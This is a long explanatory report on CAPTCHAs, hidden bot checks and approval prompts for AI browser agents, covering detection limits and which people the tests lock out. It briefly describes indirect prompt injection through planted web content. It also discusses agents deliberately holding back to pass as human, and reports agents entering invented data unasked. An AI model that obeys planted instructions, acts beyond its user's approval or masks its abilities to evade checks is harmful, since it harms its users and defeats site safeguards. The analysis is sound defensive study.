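# Controls that stop capable AI agents without locking out less capable people

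## What are these controls, and whom should they let through?

Websites try to keep automated programs out with tests that people should pass easily and programs should not. Tests that are too hard also keep people out, a problem older than the web. In the 1980s, bears in Yosemite National Park kept breaking into campground garbage bins, so the Park Service installed armored bins with a latch to swing and two bits of handle to line up. If the mechanism was too complicated, visitors could not open the bins either. One ranger's explanation was that there is "considerable overlap between the intelligence of the smartest bears and the dumbest ..." as the security writer Bruce Schneier relayed in *Human/Bear Security Trade-Off* (2006).

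Schneier did not name the ranger, and readers who went looking for the origin of the remark could not settle it. The design problem was real enough, though. In KQED's *A Brief History of Bear-Proofing In Yosemite*, the park's wildlife chief, Rachel Mazur, describes a "graveyard" of old locker designs outside her office, and one lesson from trying out prototypes on humans as well as bears: if a container takes more than two hand motions to open, people won't bother. So intelligence was only part of it. Schneier's own point was that people are smart but impatient, while a bear will work at a bin for hours. What helped hikers in the end was a portable canister that gives a bear very little to grip, which is a difference of body and not of wits. (One bear learned to roll the canisters off a cliff.)

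On the web, these controls now have to stop AI agents. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself. For example, it can operate a web browser by reading the page, choosing something to click or type, and checking what happened. Some agents run inside the user's own browser, as Google's does in Chrome. Others run elsewhere, such as the one described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, which works on its own virtual computer.

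### Four controls in one purchase

Suppose a shopper wants a T-shirt from a shop where she has no account, and she asks the agent in her browser to buy it.

When the shop's page loads, a script starts a hidden bot check, which estimates how likely the visit is to be automated or abusive without asking the visitor anything. In Google's reCAPTCHA, according to Google Cloud's documentation, the script collects signals from the start. When the visitor tries something the shop has chosen to protect, such as logging in, the script requests an assessment and receives an encrypted token, which the browser passes to the shop's server. The server sends the token back to Google and receives a risk score between 0.0 and 1.0, with codes for the reasons. The score reflects things like the browser, the network, the account's history and the visitor's conduct. Despite the name, a higher risk score in reCAPTCHA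 means lower risk. Values near 1 indicate a probable person, and most sites set the threshold at 0.5, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*.

If the score is doubtful, the shop can show a CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as typing warped letters or picking the pictures that contain a cat.

The agent's maker has added its own controls, which the shopper first meets at the sign-up form. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says the agent may hand the browser back to its user for steps such as creating an account, accepting terms of service and finalizing a payment. The shopper creates the account herself and gives the task back to the agent, which finds the T-shirt, puts it in the basket and fills in the delivery form. Before submitting the form, the agent shows her an approval prompt, which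 is a request for a person to allow an action an AI agent is about to take. Google's agent is also designed to show one before it sends a message, schedules an event or changes the user's data. The agent stops again at the payment page. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, illustrates this step with a T-shirt in the background and a "Take over task" button in front.

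She takes over and presses the button to pay, and the shop shows a last message with the total and asks her to confirm the order. This is a confirmation prompt, a message that asks users to confirm their own action before it takes effect. An approval prompt looks similar, but it asks the user to approve an action by the agent. If the agent had pressed the payment button, it would have received the shop's confirmation prompt and could have clicked through it like any other page. Only an approval prompt would have required the shopper's involvement.

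### Where CAPTCHAs came from

Rijo reports that in 1997 the search engine AltaVista put distorted text on the page where anyone could submit a web address. A group at Carnegie Mellon University and IBM coined the name CAPTCHA (Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart) in 2000. In 2003 the same group, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, formally defined the idea in *CAPTCHA*.

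Two examples show why a website would want such a control. In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own program. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. Bots caused a more serious problem for free email services by signing up for thousands of accounts every minute.

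Their definition requires that at least a share α of the human population pass the test with probability greater than β. It also requires that any program that passes with probability greater than η thereby provide a solution to a problem that AI researchers agree is hard and unsolved. The intended gap between human and machine pass rates is the distance from η up to β.

The definition sets a minimum success rate only for a share α of people, and none for the rest. With α at 0.95, one person in twenty could fail every time and the test would still qualify. The paper acknowledges that success might vary with a person's first language or with sensory disabilities, and gives the example of color-blind people facing a test that depends on telling colors apart.

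The claim that programs cannot pass the test rests on a consensus, not a proof. Von Ahn and colleagues argued that nobody can prove a program cannot pass a test that humans pass, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that passes it. A designer can only point to the current state of the art. They also accepted that many AI researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually. They saw a benefit either way, since either the test holds or somebody has solved a useful problem in AI.

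Distorted text was the first test to be replaced. *Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014) reported that software could by then read even the hardest variant with 99.8% accuracy, and announced that Google, which had bought reCAPTCHA in 2009, was replacing the warped letters with a tick box. Software analyzed how visitors behaved before, during and after the click, and gave those it could not classify a further test, such as a grid of images with a clue. *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* (Liu, 2018) presented a version that sets no test and returns only a score. The site picks a threshold and can demand more proof, such as phone verification, from visitors whose scores fall on the wrong side of it.

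Hidden scoring is not a CAPTCHA by the 2003 definition, although the product kept the name. Such scoring poses no hard problem, and it relies on data that only its operator holds, whereas von Ahn and colleagues had ruled out tests that depend on a secret database or secret code.

### Three questions

These controls address three separate questions: whether a person is there, whether the account's owner wants the action, and whether the action is safe. But people tend to talk about all of them as ways to stop bots.

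A CAPTCHA tests only whether a person is present. Hidden bot checks originally tested the same thing, but have since moved toward detecting abusive visits, whether by people or programs. A confirmation prompt checks whether the owner wants the action, on the assumption that the owner is at the keyboard. An approval prompt checks this too, and also whether the action is safe, as far as the person reading it can judge.

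A yes to one of these questions is little help in answering the others. A thief who types in a stolen password is a person and can pass a CAPTCHA without cheating, but the account's owner doesn't want anything the thief does next. In the T-shirt errand, the owner wants the purchase, but nobody is at the screen most of the time.

An agent can be unsafe even when a real person is using it for a legitimate task. Parker describes indirect prompt injection as the main new threat to browser agents. An attacker plants instructions in a web page, perhaps inside a customer review, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. It might start a payment or send private data to a stranger. Checking the shopper's identity or the task she set would not reveal the problem, because she is real and did ask for a T-shirt. The danger lies in one action the agent takes along the way. An agent can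 also go wrong without an attacker. AARP, the American organization for older people, recounts how a newspaper columnist tried Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, and it spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

### Unwanted by whom?

Checking only whether a person is present would shut out agents that do things their users would struggle to do alone. In *Accessibility and the agentic web*, Léonie Watson (2025), who is blind, describes buying clothes online as ordering six things and returning five, because even accessible shops rarely put into words what the photographs show. She describes a shopping agent that can answer her questions about a garment and add it to her basket when she tells it to. The agent cannot complete the checkout, which she finds reasonable for security reasons.

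Some small studies add evidence beyond one person's account. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, gave four blind or low-vision people a browser agent for a week. They used it on 40 platforms for tasks including shopping, travel, calendars and email. By its own report, the agent finished 84% of the 576 feasible requests, but it didn't always do what the person would have chosen. When one participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, several products tied on price, and the agent picked one without mentioning that the others came in different flavors or had better ratings. Colazzo and Anzillotti, in *“Zooming In” on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, watched one low-vision engineer use another agent in May 2026. He liked how fluid it was, but it filled in a form on a public administration website with invented data without asking him first. These users have more reason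 than most to want agents let in and to want them to stop and ask.

Other agents create fake accounts. Google Cloud lists automated account creation among the abuses its product is meant to detect, along with account takeover and the mass testing of stolen passwords. An agent that registers one account for a busy parent and an agent that registers its ten-thousandth for a spammer may do exactly the same things on a single visit, but they differ in who sent them and how often they come.

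A site may also object to an agent that its user wants. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its customers. In March 2026 a federal judge sided with Amazon in a preliminary ruling, on the principle that a platform can revoke a third party's access regardless of what the user has agreed to (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). An appeals court reversed that ruling on August 4, holding that it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), the judges relied partly on the fact that this agent routed screen information through the user's own device, so an agent on a remote virtual computer might be treated differently. The case concerned liability under two computer-access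 laws and did not settle whether a shop must let agents through its bot checks.

Some companies that sell these checks no longer treat all agents as unwanted. In April 2026, Google made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product. According to *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026), the product lets a site block malicious bots, humans and agents while welcoming legitimate users, including AI shopping assistants. The motive is probably commercial, since the same announcement cites a projection that such assistants will raise the average order value by 25%.

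### Counting the two errors

A control can go wrong in two directions. Its false rejection rate is the share of people whom it wrongly turns away. Its false acceptance rate is the share of unwanted agents that it wrongly lets through. Suppose 900 people and 100 unwanted agents try to open accounts at a shop, and the shop can run its check at either of two settings (the numbers are invented):

| Setting | People turned away | False rejection rate | Unwanted agents let in | False acceptance rate |
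|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 45 of 900 | 5% | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Strict | 90 of 900 | 10% | 10 of 100 | 10% |

The strict setting stops ten more agents but also turns away 45 more people. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much money the shop loses from each fake account and each lost customer, which the two rates don't measure.

They also leave out the mix of visitors. If only 10 unwanted agents arrive instead of 100, the lenient setting still turns away 45 people but stops only eight agents. Unwanted agents are probably not that rare on many sites. Rijo cites figures from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, showing that automated programs made 57.4% of requests for web pages in one week of mid-2026. But that figure counts page requests and includes harmless search crawlers, while a shop would need to know who is filling in its sign-up form.

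Neither rate covers agents that somebody wants, because they are neither people nor unwanted. If another 50 visitors were agents on errands like the T-shirt purchase, a check would have the same two rates whether it admitted or refused all 50.

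## Why can't a harder test solve the problem?

When the shop in the invented example moved from its lenient setting to its strict one, it raised the pass mark but did not make its check any better at telling people from agents. Harder questions can do more than a higher pass mark, but only under a condition that is easiest to see when everybody's scores are drawn as two curves.

### Two curves and a pass mark

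Suppose a check scores every visitor, giving low scores to those who look like agents (in this section, "agents" means the unwanted ones). The score could be the number of puzzles solved or the output of a hidden bot check. People and agents each have a distribution, a curve showing how often each score occurs. The site rejects everyone who scores below a chosen threshold. That threshold sets both the false rejection rate, which is the share of people below it, and the false acceptance rate, which is the share of agents above it. The range of scores that both groups produce is the overlap, and no threshold can sort everyone in it correctly.

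The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off at every threshold, plotting the share of people rejected on the horizontal axis and the share of agents blocked on the vertical axis. A check no better than guessing gives a diagonal line, and a perfect check reaches the top left corner, where it blocks every agent and rejects no people.

The area under this curve, or AUC, is the chance that the check ranks a random agent as more agent-like than a random person. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect check scores 1. AUC is a useful summary, but it averages over many thresholds that no site would use. For a shop that refuses to lose more than 1% of its customers, only the far left of the curve matters.

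### A ceiling on every detector

Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest possible gap between the share of agents and the share of people whose results fall in the same set. The set can be any group of results, such as all scores below 40. TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when people and agents never produce the same result.

Any check rejects some set of results, so the share of agents it blocks minus the share of people it blocks cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV) between agents' results and people's results. Deciding doubtful cases at random doesn't raise this limit, because it only averages several such sets. A site that wants to block 90% of agents and no more than 1% of people therefore needs a TV of at least 0.89.

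Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this fact to limit the AUC of any program that tries to tell AI text from human text:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the check rejects a share x of people, it blocks at most a share x + TV of the agents, up to all of them. The highest possible ROC curve therefore starts at height TV on the left edge, climbs at 45 degrees to the top, and then runs flat. The area above it is a triangle in the top left corner of the unit square, with two sides of length 1 − TV and an area of (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting that area from 1 gives the upper bound on AUC. If TV is 0.2, the best possible detector has an AUC below 0.7, and an AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least about 0.55.

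Sadasivan and colleagues note that the result holds for any two distributions, so it covers puzzle answers and mouse movements as well as essays, whether the detector is a simple rule or a neural network. They also showed that the bound is tight, meaning that for any human distribution, there is some machine distribution on which a detector reaches the bound exactly.

The bound doesn't rule out detection, because it doesn't determine how large TV is for a particular check. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) treats the overlap between people and agents as a property of what the detector observes, not of the detector itself. With equal numbers of people and agents, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, which is zero only if no result possible for a person is also possible for an agent. A better algorithm can get closer to this limit, but changing the limit requires observing something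 different. Adding evidence, such as typing rhythm alongside puzzle answers, never lowers TV and may raise it.

### A worked example

Suppose people's scores and agents' scores both follow normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same spread. Scores are measured in standard deviations, and about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the human average. The table shows four different values for the agents' average.

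| Agents' average, relative to people's | TV | AUC | Agents blocked if the shop rejects 1% of people | People rejected if the shop blocks 90% of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below | 0.68 | 0.92 | 37% | 24% |
| One below | 0.38 | 0.76 | 9% | 61% |
| Equal | 0 | 0.50 | 1% | 90% |
| One above | 0.38 | 0.24 | about 0.04% | 99% |

The check with a high AUC of 0.92 still lets through almost two thirds of the agents at a 1% false rejection rate. In the last row, the AUC is below 0.5 because the check usually ranks a person as more agent-like than an agent.

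Suppose the shop switches to harder puzzles. If people's and agents' scores drop by the same amount, the shop has to lower its pass mark by that amount to keep rejecting only 1% of people, and it stays in the same row of the table. Harder puzzles help only if they lower agents' scores more than people's. If they lower people's scores more, as extra blur in a picture might, the shop moves down the table.

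Agents' scores can also rise while the test stays the same. *Bot or Human?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports that ten people counted how often a letter appeared in a string of 30 characters and got every answer right. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 21% on its own and 100% with some help from the researchers.

### People who score like agents

A single curve for all people hides the differences between them. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies the TV inequality to one group at a time. A group's false rejection rate is at least the share of agents blocked minus the TV between that group and the agents. Suppose agents and some small group of people both score two standard deviations below the average person, with the same spread. The TV between them is zero, so a shop that blocks 37% of agents also rejects 37% of the group, and tightening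 the threshold to block 90% of agents raises the group's rejection rate to 90%.

In Garland's own example, which is about universities, 10% of students write so much like an AI model that the TV between their essays and the model's is only 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must then falsely accuse at least 7.5% of honest students on average, which is 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05). Protecting each student individually limits detection even more. If no student may face more than a 1% risk of a false accusation, and the student whose writing is closest to the AI's is at a TV of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

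These inputs are illustrative, as Garland says, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the argument would hold even if AI models stopped improving, because it depends on differences among people. Garland proposes collecting richer evidence than a single essay, such as drafts or an oral defense. For a website, the same logic would favor adding a different kind of evidence over making the puzzle harder, but only measured failure rates can show which groups a CAPTCHA turns away and how often.

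### Who is among the blocked?

The shop might also want to know how many of the visitors it blocked were people. Suppose 900,000 people and 100,000 agents arrive, and the shop sets its threshold to reject 1% of people. It will block 9,000 people, wherever the agents' curve lies.

With agents two standard deviations below people, the shop also blocks about 37,000 agents, so people make up about 19% of those it blocks. At one standard deviation below, it blocks about 9,200 agents, and people make up 49% of those blocked. When the curves coincide, it blocks only 1,000 agents, and 90% of the blocked visitors are people. Since people are 90% of all visitors, rejecting 1% of traffic at random would have worked as well.

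The chance that a rejected visitor is an AI depends as much on the mix of visitors as on the quality of the check. Schnell imagines a detector that correctly classifies 95% of AI essays and 95% of human ones. If 1% of the essays come from AI, only about 16% of the essays it flags are AI-written. If half come from AI, 95% of the flagged essays are. A site that doesn't know its mix of visitors can't work out this chance from the check's two error rates alone.

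### More tries and fewer tries

An agent that passes a puzzle 40% of the time looks easy to stop. But people slip up too, so a site may let a visitor who fails try again. Over five independent tries, the chance that the agent fails every time is 0.6 multiplied by itself five times, or about 8%. It passes at least once 92% of the time. (If there are some puzzles it can never do, its tries aren't independent and five of them help it less.)

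Limiting the number of tries hurts people who struggle with the test more than it hurts whoever runs the agents. With only two tries, the agent's chance of getting in falls to 64%. Someone who passes 95% of the time still gets in on more than 99% of visits, but a person who passes 40% of the time gets in on only 64%. That person wants just one account and fails to open it more than one time in three, while a spammer who sends a thousand agents still gets about 640 accounts.

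Repetition can also help the site if it asks for several passes instead of one. Von Ahn and colleagues pointed out that a program with a 10% chance of passing once has only a 1% chance of passing twice in a row. They showed that serial repetition can widen any positive gap between the pass rates of people and programs until it is as close to 1 as the designer likes. Suppose a typical person passes 90% of the time and an agent 40%. If the site demands at least four passes out of five, the person succeeds 92% of the time and the agent 9%. Similarly, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that if the two distributions differ at all, the TV between collections of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow.

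This is probably the best argument for making a test harder, and the mathematics is sound, but in practice repetition again excludes people at the lower end of the curve. Someone who passes single puzzles 60% of the time passes the four-out-of-five version only 34% of the time. The number of puzzles needed also roughly quadruples each time the gap between people's and agents' pass rates halves, and shoppers will not solve forty puzzles to make a purchase. Sadasivan and colleagues raised much the same objection about text, adding that real samples are often not independent. Repetition also stops helping once agents are as good as people, because there is no gap to widen, and if agents are better, extra puzzles increase their advantage.

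### Too good to be human

If agents do better than people, a site could reverse the test and reject visitors who do too well. In the last row of the table, where agents score one standard deviation above people, TV is 0.38, the same as when they score one standard deviation below, so the test can distinguish them from people equally well. If the shop rejects the top 1% of people instead of the bottom 1%, it blocks 9% of those agents but also turns away its most capable customers. If the agents improve to three standard deviations above people, the same rule blocks 75% of them, so on this view progress in AI makes agents easier to block.

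Turing (1950) remarked in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Wang and colleagues turned this weakness into a test for chatbots. They asked ten people to recall long lists and obscure facts, or to multiply four-digit numbers to within 10% of the right answer, with ten seconds for each question. People succeeded on 6% of the memory questions and 2% of the multiplications. Six language models, from small open ones up to GPT-4, scored between 93% and 100%, so on those figures one question would be enough to tell a model from a person.

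But the models in that experiment were trying to get the answers right, and Wang and colleagues did not test one that was holding back. An agent that can do a multiplication can also choose to get it wrong or not to try, while a person who can't do it can't choose to get it right. So an agent that is ahead of people can move its curve back towards theirs. That takes it from the last row of the table to the row above, where rejecting 1% of people at either end blocks only 1% of agents.

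Some evidence suggests that models can hold back convincingly. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and 36% of the time when it was not. Judges who based their verdict on a gap in someone's knowledge were among the most accurate, so Jones and Bergen observed that a model has to feign ignorance of things most people don't know to pass as human.

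The 73% also shows that the model and the people were distinguishable, since a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. The model seemed more human than the people did, and a detector could have used that difference, at least until somebody adjusted the persona.

Surveys are a closer comparison to websites. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reports that an AI agent built by the researcher Westwood got past questions meant to expose machines, which are easy for a model and nearly impossible for a person. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood overstates the danger to survey research as a whole. They dispute the amount of harm, but one working example is enough to show that an agent can pass this kind of question.

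Still, an agent can perform worse more easily than it can make mistakes the way people do. It has to make the same kinds of mistakes as people, at the same rate and at plausible moments. It also has to match people on everything the site measures at once. If its answers look human but its timing does not, the TV for answers and timing together can still be large. Experiments are needed to determine whether current agents work through a task the way people do.

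Rejecting visitors who do too well can work, but only while agents and their makers don't know what the site is measuring. Von Ahn and colleagues ruled out this kind of secret for CAPTCHAs. A hidden measurement may catch many agents for a while, but the site can't know how long the secret will last, and publishing enough detail for outsiders to check its error rates will probably shorten that time.

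## Which people do the tests turn away?

Only the companies that run CAPTCHAs have full records of who fails them. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik asked Google for large-scale data on reCAPTCHA, but its legal team refused (*Dazed & Confused*, 2023). So most of the data on human failure comes from paid volunteers and students, who are probably not the people most likely to fail.

### What the large studies measured

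*How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues, 2010) was the first large test of how well people solve these puzzles. The researchers copied puzzles from 21 popular schemes, 13 with distorted text and 8 with a recording, and collected more than 318,000 answers. Most came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers didn't know the right answers, so they gave each puzzle to three people and counted how often the three agreed. All three agreed on 71% of the image puzzles but only 31% of the audio ones. On another third of the audio puzzles, all three gave different answers.

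The study estimated accuracy from agreement by counting all three people as right when they gave the same answer, two as right when only two agreed, and one as right when nobody agreed. Even on these generous assumptions, people solved 87% of image puzzles and 52% of audio puzzles. Image puzzles took 9.8 seconds on average and audio puzzles took 28.4 seconds, and about half of the workers gave up on the audio tasks.

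Native English speakers were also up to 30% faster on schemes built from English words, or strings that look like English words. On image tests, they were at most about three percentage points more accurate. The gap was wider on an audio test from Slashdot, which read out an English word and then spelled it. Native speakers got 73% right in 11.7 seconds, and everyone else got 65% right in 18.4 seconds.

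*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with newer tests. Each of 1,400 Mechanical Turk workers solved ten CAPTCHAs, all of different types. Seven types came live from the companies that make them, and the researchers hosted the other three, which were all distorted text. On average, clicking a tick box took 3 to 5 seconds, choosing pictures from a grid took 15 to 32, and playing a game such as rotating an object took 18 to 42. People passed about 81% of reCAPTCHA's picture tests at both the easy and the hard setting. With hCaptcha, a rival product, accuracy fell from 81% at the easy setting to 71% at the hard one.

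Older people were slower, by about 0.09 seconds for each year of age, so a 70-year-old would take around 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. Bursztein's 2010 study had found a smaller slowdown and a very slight gain in accuracy with age. But only 58 of the 1,400 workers were 60 or older, and the oldest person in the 2010 study was 72. Neither study had enough old people to show whether people in their eighties fail more often.

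The later team also noticed that some people started the study but didn't finish it, so they ran a follow-up to count them. Of the 574 people who started, 174 (30%) quit. Those who thought they were testing an account sign-up were 120% more likely to quit than those who knew the study was about CAPTCHAs. Doubling the pay halved the quitting in the sign-up version, so many of these people could presumably have solved the puzzles but didn't think it worth the trouble, though a shop would lose them as customers either way. Because so many people quit, Searles and colleagues warn that their results describe people who are willing to solve CAPTCHAs, not users in general.

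The university study avoided the problem of paid volunteers by observing people who did not know about the study. For 13 months in 2022 and 2023, Searles and colleagues put reCAPTCHA v2, the version with the tick box, on a page at the University of California, Irvine, where students open a computing account or recover a password. The page had 3,625 users. About 80% of sessions ended at the tick box, in 1.85 seconds on average. The rest went on to pictures and took 10.3 seconds. The researchers had to infer from the timings which sessions included pictures. Google's dashboard showed 1,890 passes and 143 failures on the pictures, a pass rate of 93%.

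That is the best result in any of the large studies, but the researchers used the easiest setting, and 82% of the university's students were between 18 and 24. They chose this group knowing that it would give an "optimistic" picture. They also dropped 28 records of people who took more than a minute. The database stored a time only when somebody completed the form. Google's dashboard counted 9,538 sessions, but the department had only 9,169 timings. Some of the 369 missing sessions may have been people refreshing the page, but anyone who gave up on the CAPTCHA would also be among them.

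### Who was not in the sample

The 2010 workers were also young and educated. Their average age was 29, and more than 72% had a degree. A small comparison in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), which introduced 27 kinds of puzzle meant to stop AI agents, suggests how much participants' backgrounds can matter. People with a computer science background passed 98.8% on the first try, taking 31 seconds on average. Eight people without that background passed 85.2%. Eight is a very small sample, but a designer who had tested only colleagues with a computer science background would have reported about 1% failure instead of 15%.

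The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, run in mostly rich countries, gives a rough idea of how unusual such samples are. Its first cycle, in the 2010s, tested how well people aged 16 to 65 could solve problems on a computer. A typical Level 1 task was sorting emails into existing folders, and a Level 3 task was booking meeting rooms from requests scattered over several emails. About 5% of adults reached Level 3, 26% reached Level 2, and 43% were at Level 1 or below. The remaining quarter or so never took the computer test, because they had no computer experience, failed a check of basic skills such as using a mouse, or preferred paper.

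The second cycle, in 2022 and 2023, replaced this test with one of "adaptive problem solving," which means solving problems whose conditions change along the way. On average, 29% of adults scored at Level 1 or below. The two tests measure different things, so the drop from 43% to 29% doesn't show that people got better with computers.

Neither test contained a CAPTCHA, and neither can be converted into a false rejection rate, because someone who can't book a meeting room may still be able to spot a bus in a picture. The surveys also leave out everyone over 65 and don't measure eyesight, hearing or patience, which matter a lot here. They do show that people who find an ordinary web form difficult are a large part of the public, and that a sample of students or online workers will contain few of them.

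Whether someone passes a text CAPTCHA depends on the script as well as the person. *A Usable and Secure Bengali CAPTCHA* (2026) tested six variants of one design on people, and success ranged from 56% to 90%. Even in a test for people who read Bengali, the designer's choices could change how many fail.

### The same average, very different lockouts

Suppose a site reports that people pass its test 90% of the time, and it allows three tries. That average is compatible with very different experiences. In the table, everyone in the first population passes nine times out of ten. In the second, most people almost always pass and a tenth of them almost never do. (The numbers are invented, and each try is independent of the last.)

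| | Everyone alike | A struggling tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing one try | 90% for everyone | 99% for most people, 9% for one in ten |
| Average pass rate | 90% | 90% |
| Locked out after three tries | 1 in 1,000 | 75 in 1,000 |
| Average number of tries needed, with no limit | 1.1 | 2.0 |

Nearly all of the 75 belong to the struggling tenth, and most of them will be locked out again on their next visit. Von Ahn and colleagues' definition of a CAPTCHA allows this because its minimum pass rate applies only to a chosen share of people.

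Real data usually don't show whether many people failed a test once or a few people failed it repeatedly. In one week of 2009, according to Bursztein and colleagues, eBay served almost 14 million CAPTCHAs and its users solved 98.5% of them, which left more than 200,000 failures. Those could have come from 200,000 people who failed once and passed on the second try, or from 20,000 people who failed ten times each. The success rate would be the same. It also leaves out anyone who looked at a puzzle and asked for another one without answering.

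The same problem affects estimates of the time people lose. Bursztein's team divided the time for one attempt by the overall success rate, which assumes everyone has the same chance of passing. Google's audio test took 35 seconds and people solved it 35% of the time, so this method gives an average of about 100 seconds per user. If some people's chance is much lower than others', the true average is longer, and the people least likely to pass account for most of the time spent.

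Many people won't use all their tries. *User Perception of CAPTCHAs* (2024) reports that users who failed once often left the page, and that the main causes of failure were illegible text or images and unclear instructions. In a study reported in *IllusionCAPTCHA* (2025), 23 people kept trying existing CAPTCHAs until they succeeded, with a minute for each attempt. Most failed the first time, and some needed more than three attempts. They also often made the same mistakes as AI models, so a site can't use those wrong answers to tell the two apart.

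### Blind, low-vision and other disabled users

Disabled people are the most obvious candidates for the struggling tenth, but the existing studies are small. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) tested reCAPTCHA and a new design on 50 volunteers. The 30 people with normal sight succeeded on 82.5% of their reCAPTCHA attempts. The 20 with poor eyesight succeeded on 71% with their glasses on and 48% with them off. The study was meant to show that the new design was better, so its reCAPTCHA figures deserve some caution, but that aim doesn't easily explain why the same people did worse without their glasses.

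Blind people can't pass a picture test, because they use the web through a screen reader, a program that reads the page aloud, and it can't read distorted letters in an image. Web designers normally attach a written description to an image, but describing a CAPTCHA's picture would give the answer to every other program too. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a note from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, covers the other groups. Distorted text is harder for people with dyslexia, and arithmetic puzzles are harder for people with dyscalculia. According to the note, a test designed with the expectation that people will fail several times is itself a barrier for people with an anxiety disorder.

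Screen-reader users ranked CAPTCHA as the most problematic item on the web, ahead of menus that don't work properly and links that make no sense, according to the University of Rochester's summary of *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results* (2024). The survey, by the accessibility organization WebAIM, had 1,539 valid responses. WebAIM did not control who answered, and a ranking of problems doesn't show how many people were locked out.

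WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026) had no question about CAPTCHAs, but 115 of its 1,780 respondents (6.5%) were both blind and deaf or hard of hearing. Many of them may be unable to solve either picture or audio CAPTCHAs. In the same survey, 41% said they commonly use AI to guide them through online tasks, so some of the people CAPTCHAs exclude also use the kind of software CAPTCHAs are meant to block.

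There is much less evidence about motor impairments. Only 33 of WebAIM's respondents reported one. W3C says slider and game tests need to work with more than one kind of input device, but it gives no pass rates. It also says that people who navigate by keyboard, as many users of assistive technology do, often could not pass reCAPTCHA by ticking the box alone. They got a traditional picture test instead, apparently because a hidden check had flagged them as suspicious.

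### Why the audio version is hard for people and easy for machines

Most sites give blind users a button that plays a recording, but this works badly. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* lists a 2009 experiment by Bigham and Cavender in which people got 80% of text CAPTCHAs right but only 39% to 43% of audio ones. *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021) describes another study, in which six blind participants correctly completed 46% of reCAPTCHA's audio tests, which played eight spoken digits over voices talking backward.

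Audio tests are hard partly because listeners can't study a digit they missed the way a sighted person can study a blurred letter. They have to replay the recording, and some sites play a new one instead. They also have to remember the digits while working out where to type them. A screen reader makes this harder because it talks over the recording whenever the user moves around the page. W3C reports that people do better when they can control the audio without leaving the answer box, so some of the difficulty comes from the page rather than the test.

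A program has none of these problems. It receives the whole recording as a file, keeps every digit and doesn't have to listen to a screen reader at the same time. The site can make the test harder for a program only by adding noise, which also makes it harder for people. When Microsoft's Hotmail tried an audio test early on, four people with good hearing couldn't understand it at all. Speech recognition has since become an ordinary consumer product. W3C cites work at the University of Maryland in which a program passed Google's audio test 90% of the time.

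The site can't offer the recording only to blind people without asking visitors to prove a disability. Anyone can press the button, including whoever runs the agents, so the control is only as strong as the easier of its two tests. A site can withhold the recording from visitors who look suspicious, but that leaves a blind user who is flagged with no test they can pass. W3C describes people who pressed reCAPTCHA's audio button and got a message that their computer or network might be sending automated queries.

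Bao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Being Wrong Is Right*, tried to avoid this problem by choosing sounds that people reliably mishear. The site accepts the answer most listeners give, even though it doesn't match the recording, and a machine that analyzes the sound accurately gets it wrong. Nine older audio designs had let machines through 45% to 100% of the time, and the new ones let them through far less often. But fifty native English speakers passed one of the new tests 78% of the time, another 90%, and both together 76%, so the combined test still turns away about one honest listener in four. The design also marks people wrong if they hear the sounds unusually, which is worrying in a test that many people will take because of a disability. And like other tests that reject visitors for doing too well, it works only if agents don't deliberately give the human answer.

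### What the accessibility standard allows

W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) contain two rules that apply to CAPTCHAs. The older one lets a site use a CAPTCHA without describing its content if the site states its purpose in text and offers another version that uses a different sense. In practice, this usually means adding an audio button.

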